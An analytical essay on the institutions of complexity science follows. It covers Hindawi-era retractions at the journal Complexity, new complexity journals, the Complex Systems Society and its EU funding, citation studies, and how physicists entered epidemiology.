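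### *Complexity* and its retractions

*Complexity* switched from subscriptions to open access, which makes articles free to read, in 2017. It was one of nine Wiley journals to do so under a partnership with Hindawi, a publisher founded in Cairo. Price (2016) noted the agreement in *News Roundup* in June 2016. According to Knowledgespeak's *Wiley partners with Hindawi to transition nine journals to open access*, Hindawi took over the editorial and production work and hosted the journals on its own site. The nine journals had little in common, and included the *Journal of Food Quality* and *Occupational Therapy International*.

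Open-access publishers usually earn money from a fee for each article they accept, so they have a financial reason to accept more. Wiley later bought Hindawi outright. By then Hindawi had more than 200 journals of its own besides the nine, according to NISO's *Wiley Announces Acquisition of Hindawi* (2021).

Hindawi then had to retract an unprecedented number of articles, more than 8,000 in 2023 according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research papers, had infiltrated its special issues. Wiley estimated that the affair cost it $35 million to $40 million in revenue in one financial year, and decided to drop the Hindawi name.

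In December 2023, the journal *Complexity* published 46 retraction notices and 17 new articles, according to RePEc, an index of economics research. Many of the retracted papers had little to do with complexity science, such as those on aerobics, basketball and English speech recognition. But a few covered standard subjects in the field, including how information spreads through networks that change over time.

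The journal's true number of retractions is probably higher than 46, since the index covers only five months of 2023. But 46 is already slightly above Hindawi's average of 38 per journal, based on 8,000 retractions across about 210 journals. The index doesn't list reasons for retraction, so we can't tell how many of the journal's retracted papers came from paper mills.

*Complexity* kept its place in the main citation index, which removed several other Hindawi titles. It still has an impact factor, recently 1.7, down from 2.8 in 2020. Its scope is very broad. The four articles RePEc lists for May 2024 are about China's apple exports, a soft robot, hidden watermarks in images and the steering of automated vehicles. A November 2024 article on whether football players move like foraging animals is much closer to the field's traditional interests.

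### Five new journals in six years

Publishers have announced or launched at least five more general complexity journals since 2019.

| Journal | Publisher | Start | Who led or introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Physics: Complexity* | IOP Publishing | Announced in 2019; first issue in 2020 | Ginestra Bianconi, Queen Mary University of London |
| *Frontiers in Complex Systems* | Frontiers | 2023 | Maxi San Miguel, a physicist in Palma de Mallorca |
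| *PLOS Complex Systems* | PLOS, a nonprofit | Announced in 2023 | Hocine Cherifi |
| *npj Complexity* | Nature Portfolio | First papers in April 2024 | Laurent Hébert-Dufresne, University of Vermont |
| *Complexities* | MDPI | February 2025 | José Mendes, University of Aveiro |

They joined the first two and a few other older journals, such as *Advances in Complex Systems*, from the late 1990s, and the *Journal of Complex Networks*, from 2013.

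The editors mostly say they started their journals because work between disciplines has no obvious place to be published. San Miguel, in *Frontiers in Complex Systems*, writes that much complexity research is "not recognized by any of the well-established disciplines". His journal shares sections with the publisher's specialized titles, so that a paper can also reach readers in fields such as neuroscience. Bianconi said she wanted to represent the whole field and its most advanced results, according to Davies (2019), in *Journal of Physics*. Cherifi hoped to "break down disciplinary boundaries", according to a PLOS announcement.

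In an interview with Brown, a science writer at Vermont, Hébert-Dufresne said that editors from Nature Portfolio asked him around 2020 to lead a new journal on network science. He didn't think the field needed one. He wanted a journal that would get researchers in different disciplines to talk to each other, which he said should have existed 30 years ago.

Hébert-Dufresne gave the example of a study in which two computer scientists and a philosopher tested how well people recognize deepfake videos. When they first tried to publish it, reviewers asked why they had not preregistered the experiment by recording their plans in advance, as psychologists now often do. One of the three had never heard of the practice. Hébert-Dufresne thought the omission had not harmed the science, and *npj Complexity* accepted the paper.

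The reviewers had a point, though, because preregistration makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results, a practice that can mislead computer scientists as easily as psychologists. Editors of an interdisciplinary journal have to decide which disciplines' safeguards to require. The authors were Hébert-Dufresne's colleagues at Vermont, so this is not the most neutral example of good work that other journals wouldn't publish.

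*The path of complexity* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2024), written by the founding editors of *npj Complexity*, makes the same general case. One of the editors, Luis Zaman, has tenure in both ecology and complex systems at Michigan. The journal marked its first anniversary with special collections on artificial life, information warfare and group decision-making (Hébert-Dufresne, 2025, *npj Complexity*).

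Hébert-Dufresne, who edits one of the field's most prominent journals, also told Brown that he doesn't think complexity science is a science, because it has no shared set of questions, systems or tools. He uses "complexity" to signal openness to other disciplines and unusual ideas, so he left "science" out of the journal's title.

### Did researchers or publishers want them?

The shortage of places to publish seems real, since several editors describe it independently and researchers had complained about disciplinary boundaries for decades. But it would justify only one or two new journals. It doesn't explain why five publishers started journals with similar aims within six years, when *Complex Systems*, *Complexity* and *Advances in Complex Systems* already existed.

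Publishers had their own reasons for starting these journals. Nature Portfolio approached Hébert-Dufresne and at first wanted a different journal. All five titles are open access, so each new paper can bring in a fee, and a broad scope attracts papers from many fields. The list of topics in Mendes (2025), published in *Complexities*, includes computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. Despite the similar name, it is largely a separate subject from complexity science.

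The publishers also promote themselves at the field's main conference. MDPI announced in *Meet Us at the Conference on Complex Systems 2025* that it would have a booth there for nine of its journals. A year later, MDPI journals sponsored awards for presentations and posters, and *Complexity* sponsored one for the best reviewer, according to the Complex Systems Society's *Program* for 2026.

Some of the five publishers are less commercial than others. PLOS is a nonprofit, and IOP Publishing belongs to a scientific society, the Institute of Physics. IOP charged nothing for papers submitted before the end of May 2020, and PLOS's flat-fee arrangement lets institutions reduce or remove the charge to authors. These policies make it easier to publish, but they also help a new journal fill its first issues.

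Interest in the field rose after the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on complex systems, and that may have encouraged the later journal launches. The prize can't explain the first launch, in 2019, and Nature Portfolio probably approached Hébert-Dufresne before the prize too. Most likely, researchers wanted somewhere to send interdisciplinary work, and competition between publishers led them to launch five journals. The number of papers each journal receives after its introductory discounts end would be better evidence than the launch editorials.

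The Complex Systems Society criticizes the publishing business in a manifesto on its *About* page. It calls open-access fees "exorbitant" and objects to judging researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. It says that young researchers and those in poorer countries suffer most, and it promises to support journals that are free of charge. By that standard, Wolfram's 1987 journal does better than most of the new ones. Yet the society accepts sponsorship from MDPI and Wiley journals, and Mendes introduced MDPI's *Complexities* the year after his term as the society's president ended.

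### A society founded with European money

SFI never put much effort into a scientific society, but Li Vigni considers the Complex Systems Society one of the main things that gave the European community its structure. A small group, mostly physicists and graduates of France's École Polytechnique, organized the first European Conference on Complex Systems in Turin with help from two European Commission officials. The group launched the society there on December 7, 2004.

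The Commission began funding this community before the society existed. Times Higher Education's *European Conference on Complex Systems* (2005) names two Commission-funded projects, Exystence and ONCE-CS, as supporters of both the Turin conference and the next one, in Paris. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists Exystence as a network with a coordinator in Turin and 51 other participants. The network planned long workshops, a website and an archive of papers, and its stated aims included "community building".

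ONCE-CS (Open Network of Centres of Excellence in Complex Systems) was a three-year project that ended in 2008, according to KWARC's *ONCE-CS*. Its coordinator was in Milton Keynes, England, and its 22 other participants included one in Santa Fe. Under the project description in CORDIS, the participants would identify fundamental questions common to many kinds of complex systems, help researchers work together on them, support centers and prepare a European doctorate. They would also help form a "vigorous self-sustaining" society to take over the work of both projects when the grants ran out.

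This was a sensible use of temporary money, because a society has few fixed costs and members' fees can cover some of them. A common European doctorate was much harder to set up because it depended on universities, and there is little sign that one followed.

### The roadmap and the €100 million

The project also produced a research roadmap, which Paul Bourgine, the founder of the Paris institute, edited with Jeffrey Johnson in 2006. Officials can use such a roadmap to write calls for proposals on the questions that researchers in a field consider important. Bourgine and Johnson wanted mathematics, computer science and statistical physics to supply new ways of describing complex systems in every discipline. They predicted that the new science would be "the foundation of Europe's wealth and influence" in this century. The Complex Systems Society still makes nearly the same prediction on its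 website, but no longer specifies which region will lead.

The figure of more than €100 million for the Commission's spending from 2004 to 2015 is an informed estimate, which Li Vigni got by email from one British mathematician who had evaluated such projects. That is somewhat more than €8 million a year, shared among many universities, and less than SFI's annual budget. But it was a large sum for a field that needs little equipment, and it paid for research in many places that had no wealthy donor.

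The Commission was already funding the community when the society started, so the society can't have won the initial funding. It may have helped the funding continue. One interviewee told Li Vigni that the conferences became "a place for visibility, a place for real discussion, a place for lobbying".

In *Complex systems science*, Johnson, Bourgine and Hales (2009) lobbied the Commission for a major new program, based on a questionnaire sent to many scientists in the field. They argued that computer systems had themselves become complex systems, which could not adapt or repair themselves and often failed when someone added new parts. As evidence of practical value, they cited a company whose agent-based software managed 2,000 London taxis in real time. They also claimed that European funding had created a well-connected community of about 2,000 researchers.

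Johnson and colleagues admitted that complexity researchers, "perhaps not surprisingly", viewed their field as essential to computing. The Commission published the report with a notice that its views were the authors' own. Complexity funding continued for several more years, but it's unclear how much the report contributed.

Some of the money also went to people with only a loose connection to the field. A Commission official told Li Vigni that complexity had sometimes looked "sexy" enough to attract applicants who claimed to have ideas from the field but had none. The €100 million therefore overstates the Commission's spending on complexity research, although it is hard to say by how much.

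National governments also funded complexity research. Nine European research councils and ministries formed a consortium to coordinate their support, according to CORDIS. This was useful because a field spread across departments can easily go unfunded when each committee of a national funding agency expects another to pay.

### How the society works

The Complex Systems Society is cheap to join. Anyone who pays to attend its annual conference can activate a year's membership at no extra cost, and others can pay an annual fee starting at €1, according to the society's *Joining the CSS Society*. Members can vote and post news and job openings on the website, and young scientists can apply for financial support. The society doesn't appear to publish its total membership. Since many people join through the conference, the number probably depends heavily on attendance at the last one.

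Members of the Complex Systems Society elect a president for three years. The society's *Society Governance* page describes a council of 57, with 19 seats up for renewal each year, and an executive committee of 12, which replaces four of its members each year from the council. Council members can serve only two terms in a row. The society repeated an election after approving some candidates who had already reached this limit, according to its *Ballot results 2023* (2023).

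This arrangement makes the society less dependent on its founders than many centers are. Bourgine was president until 2012. The next four presidents, Alessandro Vespignani, Yamir Moreno, Guido Caldarelli and José Mendes, were all physicists known for work on networks, the specialty that probably drove the boom in centers. Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist, succeeded Mendes in 2024.

Network scientists also have their own society and annual conference. Hébert-Dufresne helped host the conference in Québec in 2024, and *npj Complexity* sponsored it. The Complex Systems Society therefore has to offer them something they can't get within their specialty, presumably contact with people who study complex systems in other ways.

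### A conference that moved beyond Europe

The society declared itself international in 2006, but its conference kept "European" in its name until 2014. The Complex Systems Society's *Annual Conference on Complex Systems (ECCS or CCS)* lists the first global edition in the United States in 2015 and later ones in Mexico, Singapore and Brazil. Of the twelve editions from 2015 to 2026, six were in Europe, five were elsewhere and one was entirely online. The society still has strong European roots, but researchers on other continents now have a regular chance to attend its conference without a long flight.

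The 2026 conference took place at Binghamton University in New York State and online from October 9 to 16. The Complex Systems Society's *CCS 2026* lists the university's complexity center and the society's northeastern United States chapter among the sponsors. Hiroki Sayama, one of the two general chairs, also edits the journal *Complexity*. The same person can therefore help to run a center, a journal and a conference, which makes coordination easier but leaves much of the work to a few people.

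Young researchers held their own events for two days before the main program. The week included sessions on using AI in research and on getting published, and a discussion of science and human rights. Members also organized 12 specialized meetings, called satellites, on subjects ranging from computational social science to sports and contemplative practices such as meditation.

The previous year's conference, in Siena, Italy, had accepted 27 satellites, according to Complex Systems Society (2025). Binghamton had far fewer, but most of them lasted one or two days, while those in Siena seem to have lasted half a day each. If so, both conferences had about 13 days of satellite sessions in total. Attendance figures would be a better measure of whether the society is growing. The society has planned well ahead, with the 2027 conference set for Wrocław, Poland, and a host already chosen for 2028.

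### What a society can and can't do

A society can include people whose universities have no complexity center, while a center mainly serves people who are nearby or whom it can afford to invite. An epidemiologist who is the only network modeler in a medical school can present at the society's conference, join a satellite meeting and meet possible collaborators without persuading the school to set up a center.

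The society can also outlast the centers that support it. Oxford hosted the conference in 2006 and Warwick in 2009. Oxford's center, CABDyN, has since become inactive and Warwick's has stopped recruiting students, but the conference moved to other hosts. The society has written a guide so that new hosts can learn from earlier ones.

A society can also speak for the whole field. Its elected president can claim to represent researchers in many countries, while a center that asks a government for money is asking mainly for itself. The Complex Systems Society has spoken for the field on more than funding, including in a manifesto on publishing and an open letter on academic freedom and human rights.

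The society has had a weaker effect on its members' identity. It explicitly aims to give complexity scientists a sense of identity, and the interviewee who described the lobbying also told Li Vigni that the conferences had created "a public notion of group identity". But a French geographer told him, "I don't feel more complexity scientist than geographer", and he found that nearly all his interviewees felt much the same.

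The society cannot create professorships, grant tenure or award degrees. It can promise to ignore impact factors when it chooses prizewinners, but the departments that hire those people can still consider impact factors. Members can advertise jobs on its website, but a university or another employer has to create them.

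## How far has complexity science changed other disciplines?

Complexity scientists can have their own journals and conferences without changing how researchers in other fields work. Citations are some evidence of wider influence, because a biologist who takes up a method from physics usually cites a source for it.

*Complex Systems Science: Dreams of Universality, Reality of Interdisciplinarity* (Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues, 2012) is the largest citation study of the field. All seven researchers belonged to the complex systems institutes in Lyon or Paris, so they were studying their own community. In December 2008 they searched a large index of scientific papers for terms such as "self-organization" and "complex network", chosen with colleagues in Lyon. They found 215,305 papers and concentrated on the 141,098 published from 2000 to 2008.

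### Measuring how closely two papers are related

The Lyon group linked papers by bibliographic coupling, which measures how much two reference lists overlap:

coupling = references in common ÷ √(references in paper A × references in paper B)

Suppose a paper on measles has 25 references, a paper on online rumors has 36, and they share six. Their coupling is 6 ÷ √(25 × 36) = 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2. If the lists had 100 and 144 references and still shared six, the coupling would be 6 ÷ 120, or 0.05. Coupling ranges from 0 for papers with no shared references to 1 for papers with identical lists.

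This measure works for papers too new to have citations, and it gives obscure and famous papers equal weight. It also reflects what researchers chose to cite.

The group then sorted the papers into communities using an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest modularity, meaning that links inside communities are much stronger than they would be if the same papers were linked at random. A second run split most of the communities into subfields.

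Two communities, complex networks and self-organized criticality, were too tightly knit to split. Self-organized criticality is a theory of systems that drift by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can set off a large avalanche. The average coupling between two papers on complex networks was more than 80 times that between two papers in the ecology subfield.

### What the subfields had in common

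Grauwin and colleagues found several separate kinds of modeling at the center of the map. If complexity science had a universal theory, the center should have been a group of theoretical papers that all the others drew on.

They also measured how much each reference linked the subfields on the map. For each pair of subfields, they calculated what fraction of the links between them involved a given reference, then combined the results so that every pair counted equally. *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of computer routines for common calculations, scored highest, with 1.25% of the total. Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory had 0.61%, and a 1953 paper on simulation with random numbers had 0.51%. Two books on self-organization, the idea that order can arise from local interactions without a planner, came next.

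The study concluded that computer methods and the idea of self-organization held the field together. But even *Numerical Recipes* accounted for very little, and the top 20 references together made up only about 6.5% of the total. The study also had no comparison group. Physicists and biologists outside complexity science use computers too, so *Numerical Recipes* might also link a random sample of their papers.

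The evidence against a universal theory is stronger. A 2002 review of network theory by Réka Albert and Albert-László Barabási was the most cited reference in the papers from 2000 to 2008, but it mainly connected complex networks with self-organized criticality. According to the study, modelers supplied more than 90% of the citations to such theoretical papers, though its footnote attributes only 80% of this review's citations to physics and mathematics and the other 20% to biology and more applied fields. That 20% is about 1,060 citations, so the review had some influence outside theory.

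Self-organization did not become the universal theory that many scientists had hoped for in the 1980s, but it led to active research on cells, surfaces and the growth of materials. By the 2000s, the groups working on these subjects had closer ties to their own disciplines than to one another, and no reference was among the ten most used in every group.

### Trading zones

Much of the exchange between disciplines took place through small groups of specialists. Grauwin and colleagues call these groups "trading zones", a term from the historian of science Peter Galison. He compared scientists from different fields to peoples who want to trade but have no common language, and so develop a simplified one.

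The clearest example came from DNA chips, which produced far more data on gene activity than biologists could sort by hand. Some computer scientists already had a suitable tool, a type of neural network that groups similar items, and a subfield formed to apply such methods to the new data. Its 628 papers made up 2.3% of those on neural networks but accounted for 46.3% of the links between neural network research and biology. Biologists cited the results, which suggests they found them useful.

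Another trading zone, computational systems biology, carried about half of the links between biology and dynamical systems, the mathematics of change over time. But its members cited biologists much more than biologists cited them. Similarly, papers on complex networks often mentioned experiments to show that their models mattered, but experimenters rarely cited the models.

The total number of citations between two disciplines can exaggerate the influence of one on the other, because a physicist who cites fifty biology papers adds fifty citations without changing biology. Barabási had more influence on biology with an introduction to networks that he and Zoltán Oltvai wrote for biologists, which got most of its citations from biology.

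### How much of the sample was complexity science?

The study's biggest weakness is a search term that matched any paper containing both "control" and a word beginning with "complex". This term matched 116,017 records, or 54% of the total, and about 40% of the papers were in the sample only because of it. A paper on how a protein complex controls cell division would qualify, even if it made no use of complexity science.

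The third most cited reference in the database is a 1970 paper by Ulrich Laemmli, which biologists cite for a standard way of separating proteins. This suggests that the database includes a great deal of ordinary laboratory biology.

Grauwin and colleagues knew that their data included irrelevant papers and kept them to test whether their method would work despite them. Most of these papers ended up in a few communities at the edge of the map, such as immunology and cell death, so they probably did little to distort the center.

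The extra papers may have distorted the ranking of references more. Every pair of subfields counted equally, and each irrelevant biology subfield added dozens of pairs. The top 20 includes the discovery of DNA's structure, the human genome, a cell biology textbook and a method for isolating RNA, none of which is an obvious foundation for complexity science. *Numerical Recipes* would probably still come first without the extra papers, since its score was twice the runner-up's.

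The result for DNA chips looks more reliable. It depends on references that biologists shared with neural network researchers, and a typical paper on immune cells would have few of those. The best check would be to repeat the analysis without the papers that were included only because of the word "control".

### Growth in the keyword "complexity"

A more recent study, *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords* (Araújo, Abreu and Louçã, 2023), compared papers from 2000–2004 with papers from 2019–2023 in seven research areas. The number of papers whose authors listed "complexity" as a keyword roughly quadrupled on average.

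But scientists were publishing more overall, and the index grew from about 4 million articles in the first period to 10 million in the second. A keyword that appeared on 100 papers in the first period would have to appear on 250 in the second to keep its share. Dividing the growth in each area by 2.5 corrects for this.

| Area | Growth in papers with the keyword | Growth after correction |
|---|---|---|
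| Physics | 6.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Economics and business | 6.25 times | 2.5 times |
| Sociology and social sciences | 5.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Average of all seven areas | about 4 times | about 1.6 times |

The keyword therefore became about 60% more common on average, a real increase but much less than a quadrupling. The correction is rough because it uses the growth of the whole index. If the number of economics papers had quadrupled, for example, the corrected figure for economics would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6. The researchers collected their data in May 2023, so the second period was incomplete, but this should have reduced both the keyword count and the total.

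A bigger problem is that people use "complexity" to mean different things. In computer science, mathematics and biology, the keyword that most often accompanied it was "computational complexity", which is largely a separate subject. Economists use "economic complexity" for the variety and sophistication of what a country produces. Araújo and colleagues acknowledge that this has little in common with the study of complex systems and has helped inflate the numbers.

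Keyword counts also show a change in the terms that researchers list alongside "complexity" on their papers. In the early 2000s these were often general ideas such as chaos, fractals and emergence. Two decades later they were more often subjects from the researchers' own disciplines, such as biodiversity, aging or leadership. This could mean that complexity science had matured and found practical uses, or that more people were using "complexity" in its everyday sense. A keyword count can't distinguish between the two, so someone would have to read a sample of the papers.

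### Do people who share a method read one another?

Agent-based models provide a more specific test because researchers in many disciplines now use them. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026) collected 22,936 articles on these models and used a language model to sort them by subject. They then checked whether ecologists, epidemiologists and cancer researchers cited one another's work. To estimate the citation patterns that chance alone would produce, they shuffled the subject labels 1,000 times among papers from the same year.

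| Subject | Citations to papers in the same subject | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 83% | 58–65% |
| Epidemiology | 81% | 12–16% |
| Cancer research | 69% | 2–5% |

Of 2,195 authors with at least two papers, 91% had published in only one of these subjects. Ecologists also have their own name for the method, "individual-based model", while epidemiologists mostly switched to "agent-based model" after about 2010.

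Some of this separation is expected, because a paper on fish stocks has little reason to cite one on tumors. Pugh and colleagues also counted only citations between biology papers in their sample. If an ecologist and a cancer researcher had learned from the same general guide to simulation, the study would not count that connection, which is the kind the Lyon group found most important.

There are similar divisions elsewhere. Araújo and colleagues describe a study of 1,302 papers on agent-based models in finance, which found that economists and physicists who study markets published in separate journals and mostly cited their own side. Raimbault (2018), in *Reconciling complexities*, reported that the literatures on systems engineering and complex systems had only two papers in common. But he built both literatures from the papers citing just two surveys, and his totals imply a larger overlap.

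Complexity methods have spread to many disciplines without bringing those disciplines much closer together. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped for a unified science, but an ecologist can still benefit from a good simulation without reading cancer research.

### How physicists became epidemiologists

The most successful case is probably computational epidemiology, which uses network theory and agent-based models to study how disease spreads. Scientists had modeled epidemics mathematically since the 1920s, and in the early 2000s a few physicists began to add networks of contacts, travel and other connections to these models. By 2023 about twenty teams in richer countries specialized in this work.

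None of the founders had a background in public health, and health officials were at first reluctant to treat them as colleagues. *Les modélisateurs de l'épidémie de la Covid-19* (Li Vigni, 2023), which is based largely on interviews with the modelers, explains how the founders won acceptance.

The physicists first learned the terminology of epidemiology. They then published forecasts of epidemics that were still under way, at the risk of being publicly wrong. According to Li Vigni, forecasts that came true impressed health officials more than elegant equations did. The physicists also built trust with people in health agencies and ministries, during emergencies such as Ebola and in ordinary flu seasons. Finally, hospitals and health research centers hired some of them as epidemiologists.

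Some complexity researchers now hold posts in public health and medicine. Alessandro Vespignani, a network scientist and former president of the Complex Systems Society, has a doctorate in physics and is now a professor of public health and health sciences, according to Northeastern University's *Alessandro Vespignani* page. Vittoria Colizza, who has written about epidemic models with him, is head of research at INSERM, France's national institute for medical research. Her page at the EPIcx lab also lists a post in the Sorbonne's medical faculty.

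Northeastern's Network Science Institute says that it reports its results to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that they use its recommendations to set policy, but it doesn't name the policies.

These teams were well established when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Li Vigni writes that Western governments based some of their decisions, including lockdowns, on the modelers' work. He cites a newspaper profile of Neil Ferguson, a British epidemiologist, which is weak evidence about the network scientists as a group.

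The sociologist Gianluca Manzo argued that the most influential COVID-19 models made little use of network science, in an article titled *Complex Social Networks are Missing in the Dominant COVID-19 Epidemic Models* (Manzo, 2020). In a French essay that spring, *Les réseaux sociaux dans la lutte contre le Covid-19* (Manzo, 2020), he argued that the predictions behind health policy left out what social scientists knew about networks. Manzo specializes in social networks, so he had a professional interest in this argument, and he was writing only a few months into the pandemic. But if he was right, physicists had gained a place in public health before network science, their most distinctive idea, had much effect on the main models.

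The pandemic also drew in people who had never studied disease. In April 2020 France's national research center invited scientists with modeling skills from any field to help. Economists, geographers and others started a website, CoVprehension, to answer the public's questions with simple models. They described the epidemic as a complex system and argued that diseases, opinions and computer viruses spread in similar ways. Calling the epidemic a complex system gave them a reason to work on a subject in which they had no credentials.

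### Why geography was harder to change

Researchers in Sweden, France and the English-speaking countries established quantitative geography as a specialty in the 1960s, and from the 1980s some of them used complexity methods to study how cities grow. But the specialty remained on the edge of geography. A French quantitative geographer told Li Vigni that colleagues who use qualitative methods criticized this work as reductionist and of no use to theory.

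Millington and Wainwright (2017), in *Mixed qualitative-simulation methods*, measured how far agent-based models had spread in geography journals. More than half of the papers found in a December 2014 search were in three journals, which were technical or North American. Many geography journals had none.

Thomas Schelling's 1969 model of segregation illustrates the dispute over what complexity science can offer geography. Schelling imagined people who move until a certain share of their neighbors belong to their own group. Even if everyone is happy to live in a mixed area and only slightly prefers their own group, the neighborhoods can become highly segregated. The model leaves out wealth, class, and what living in a neighborhood means to its residents, which many geographers consider the most interesting questions.

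Millington and Wainwright reply that every description leaves something out, including an ethnographer's. They suggest alternating between simulations and qualitative research, so that interviews improve the model and the model raises new questions for interviews. They also think modelers partly caused the problem by not explaining how simulation differs from the statistical methods that many geographers had already rejected.

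More recent evidence is a little more favorable. *Agent-Based Models and Geography*, a blog post from October 2024, announces a chapter on these models in an encyclopedia of human geography and says that they have "gained widespread adoption" in the discipline. Modelers wrote the chapter, but the encyclopedia's editor evidently thought that human geographers should know about the method. It may have become common in some parts of the discipline while remaining rare in others.

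### What made the difference

Epidemiologists could check complexity scientists' work quickly, because a forecast of next month's flu cases can be tested within weeks. A model of how a city grows may take decades to test. If geographers mainly want to understand what a place means to people, even an accurate forecast won't answer their question.

Epidemiology and geography had different histories with mathematics. Epidemiologists already used equations, so the physicists only had to persuade them that networks improved their models. Geographers had been arguing about quantitative methods since the 1960s, and a new kind of computer model revived that argument.

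Public health also had more employers. A physicist who couldn't get a job in an epidemiology department might find work at a hospital, a medical research institute or a health agency. Quantitative geographers also hoped to advise governments and companies, but their field had nothing like a pandemic, when ministers needed numbers within days.

With only two cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. The forecasts probably came first, because health institutions had little reason to hire physicists before seeing that they could be useful. The jobs then sustained the change. The contrast is also limited, since in 2021 Li Vigni still described both specialties as relatively marginal in their disciplines.

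### What did the centers add?

Even when a complexity method has clearly changed a discipline, complexity centers may not deserve the credit. Li Vigni lists about a dozen methods common in complexity science, including network theory, cellular automata and machine learning. He finds that all of them existed before the Santa Fe Institute, except for one version of agent-based modeling that Christopher Langton developed.

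The mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam worked on cellular automata in the 1940s, and Schelling published his model 15 years before SFI opened. According to Pugh and colleagues, ecologists developed individual-based models independently of the agent-based models in the social and computer sciences. SFI nevertheless claimed some credit for the pandemic models, under the headline *Coronavirus models tap SFI innovations*.

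Centers also shouldn't get too much credit for computational epidemiology. Vespignani and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras published one of the field's founding papers in 2001. Vespignani moved to Indiana University in 2004, where he became the first director of a center for complex networks. That center can't have inspired the paper, though it may have helped him turn the idea into a research program.

If Shalizi's argument about surplus physicists is right, some of them would probably have started studying epidemics and markets even if nobody had founded a complexity center.

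Centers most likely made it easier for scientists to move between disciplines. Li Vigni met scientists who had joined complexity science temporarily to get from physics into epidemiology or the social sciences. A physicist moving into epidemiology needs to meet people who know about diseases, and has few ways to do so inside a physics department. The Santa Fe Institute held workshops of one or two weeks where two to three dozen people from different disciplines each presented their work and then looked for connections.

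Centers also produced software that outsiders could use. Langton's Swarm let researchers build agent-based models without writing everything from scratch. The Paris institute developed OpenMOLE, a platform that runs a model thousands of times on a shared network of computers to see how it behaves under different assumptions. Raimbault used it for 30,000 simulations of transport networks, many based on how slime mold grows toward food. He found that the slime-mold designs usually balanced cost and efficiency better than a simple branching network did. Raimbault worked at the Paris institute, so his study is better evidence of what the platform can do than of how widely it is used.

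Researchers could test the effect of centers by comparing universities. Michigan's center opened in 1999. If the university's epidemiologists and political scientists then took up network methods sooner than those at similar universities without a center, the center may have helped. Researchers would also have to check the years before 1999, because a university that creates a complexity center probably already has unusually interested professors.

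### Does an absorbed idea keep its name?

The influence of complexity science is hard to measure because once a discipline fully accepts a method, its members may stop calling it complexity science. A medical researcher who models contacts between patients can call the work epidemiology. Some economists have predicted the same for their subject, saying that complexity economics was "becoming just economics". In such cases, a count of the word "complexity" would show a decline just when the influence was greatest.

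Ideas can also change meaning while keeping their names. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) used almost 90,000 articles to study how terms such as "tipping point" and "critical transition" moved between fields. "Tipping point" went from sociology to climate science, while ideas about critical transitions went from physics and mathematics to ecology.

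The physicists' standard example of a critical transition is a piece of iron that becomes magnetic as it cools. Below a certain temperature, its magnetism grows gradually from zero. People in other fields often use the term for a change that is sudden and hard to reverse, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. Krueger and colleagues conclude that these ideas became less precise but more widely useful as they spread. Borrowing the term is still a sign of influence, but a lake ecologist who uses it has not necessarily adopted the physicists' theory.

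The influence of complexity science can also be overstated if every theory about interacting people is counted as part of the field. The sociologist Brian Castellani, who has spent years mapping the field, writes in *Brian Castellani on the Complexity Sciences* that many social theorists had important insights into complexity without using the label. He gives the example of Michel Foucault, whose ideas didn't come from complexity science, though Castellani found them useful for his own models of health.

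Castellani also describes the complexity sciences as a revolution more in method than in theory, which agrees with the Lyon group's findings. That suggests following methods from paper to paper, whatever their users call them. A researcher could take recent disease models from medical schools, find the references cited for their network methods, and trace those back to physicists, complexity centers or earlier epidemiologists.

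## What does the lack of departments cost, and is the field a failed discipline?

A discipline can adopt a complexity method without hiring the people who brought it. The lack of departments therefore mainly harms individual careers, and Li Vigni's interviews provide the fullest account of them.

For his doctorate in sociology, Li Vigni conducted 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States, 115 of them complexity scientists. The others included staff, journalists, policymakers and specialists in other theories of complexity. He focused on SFI and the Complex Systems Institute in Paris, and asked people about their careers, their methods, their ties to institutions and their view of the field.

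Only six of the 115 complexity scientists still supported making complexity a discipline. Five of the six were what Li Vigni calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who raise money and build institutions for the field. The interviews centered on two of the field's main institutes, where support is, if anything, likely to be higher than in the field as a whole, so the true share is probably no higher than the 5% he found.

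Most of the others described complexity as an approach or a frame of mind. A physicist in Lyon called it a "comfortable umbrella for interdisciplinarity". The doctoral students and postdocs Li Vigni met on his visits said they had come for a particular technique, approach or researcher, never for the study of complexity itself.

A smaller, more recent study had a similar result. For the master's thesis *Living in Complexity*, Feliciangeli (2026) interviewed seven researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, including its president, and reported that none of them defined themselves as a complexity scientist. One came close, but felt like a complexity scientist mainly among pure physicists and like a physicist among complexity scientists. If the hub, with its large resident staff, doesn't give people a clear professional identity, a center they visit for two weeks a year is unlikely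 to.

### What members gain and what they risk

Complexity science gives its members allies, which many of them need because they hold minority views in their own disciplines, at least when they join. Li Vigni's example is a group of ecologists, mathematicians and physicists from several continents, most of them SFI members, who want general mathematical theories of ecosystems. An ecologist whose colleagues prefer to study one lake or forest at a time can find co-authors in such a group, and can tell skeptical colleagues that other scientists take the idea seriously.

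Members also share software and computing time, can apply together for grants none of them would win alone, and have somewhere to do unusual work. A computer scientist at the Paris institute told Li Vigni that some people go there to "have fun" outside their disciplines, but have to stay inside them if they want to advance.

The main risk is that people will struggle to find a permanent job afterward. One of the Vienna researchers told Feliciangeli that people in complex systems can connect many subjects but aren't considered experts in any of them, so "no one takes you as a professor". Another was unsure which subject to choose for a habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in Austria and some other countries. Computer science was possible, and so was research methods for economics and the social sciences, but the researcher had also published in physics journals.

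Some complexity researchers leave the word "complexity" out of their project titles and keywords because the label can seem oversold to other scientists. This is sensible for each researcher, but it makes the field look smaller than it is and leaves the label to the people who promote it most.

These interviews can't show how common the job problem is. Li Vigni doesn't say how many former members failed to find a permanent post, and he supports the warning partly with research on other interdisciplinary fields. He also met most of his complexity scientists through the institutes, so the interviews may miss people who left research and understate the problem. However, people on short contracts in any field worry about their next job.

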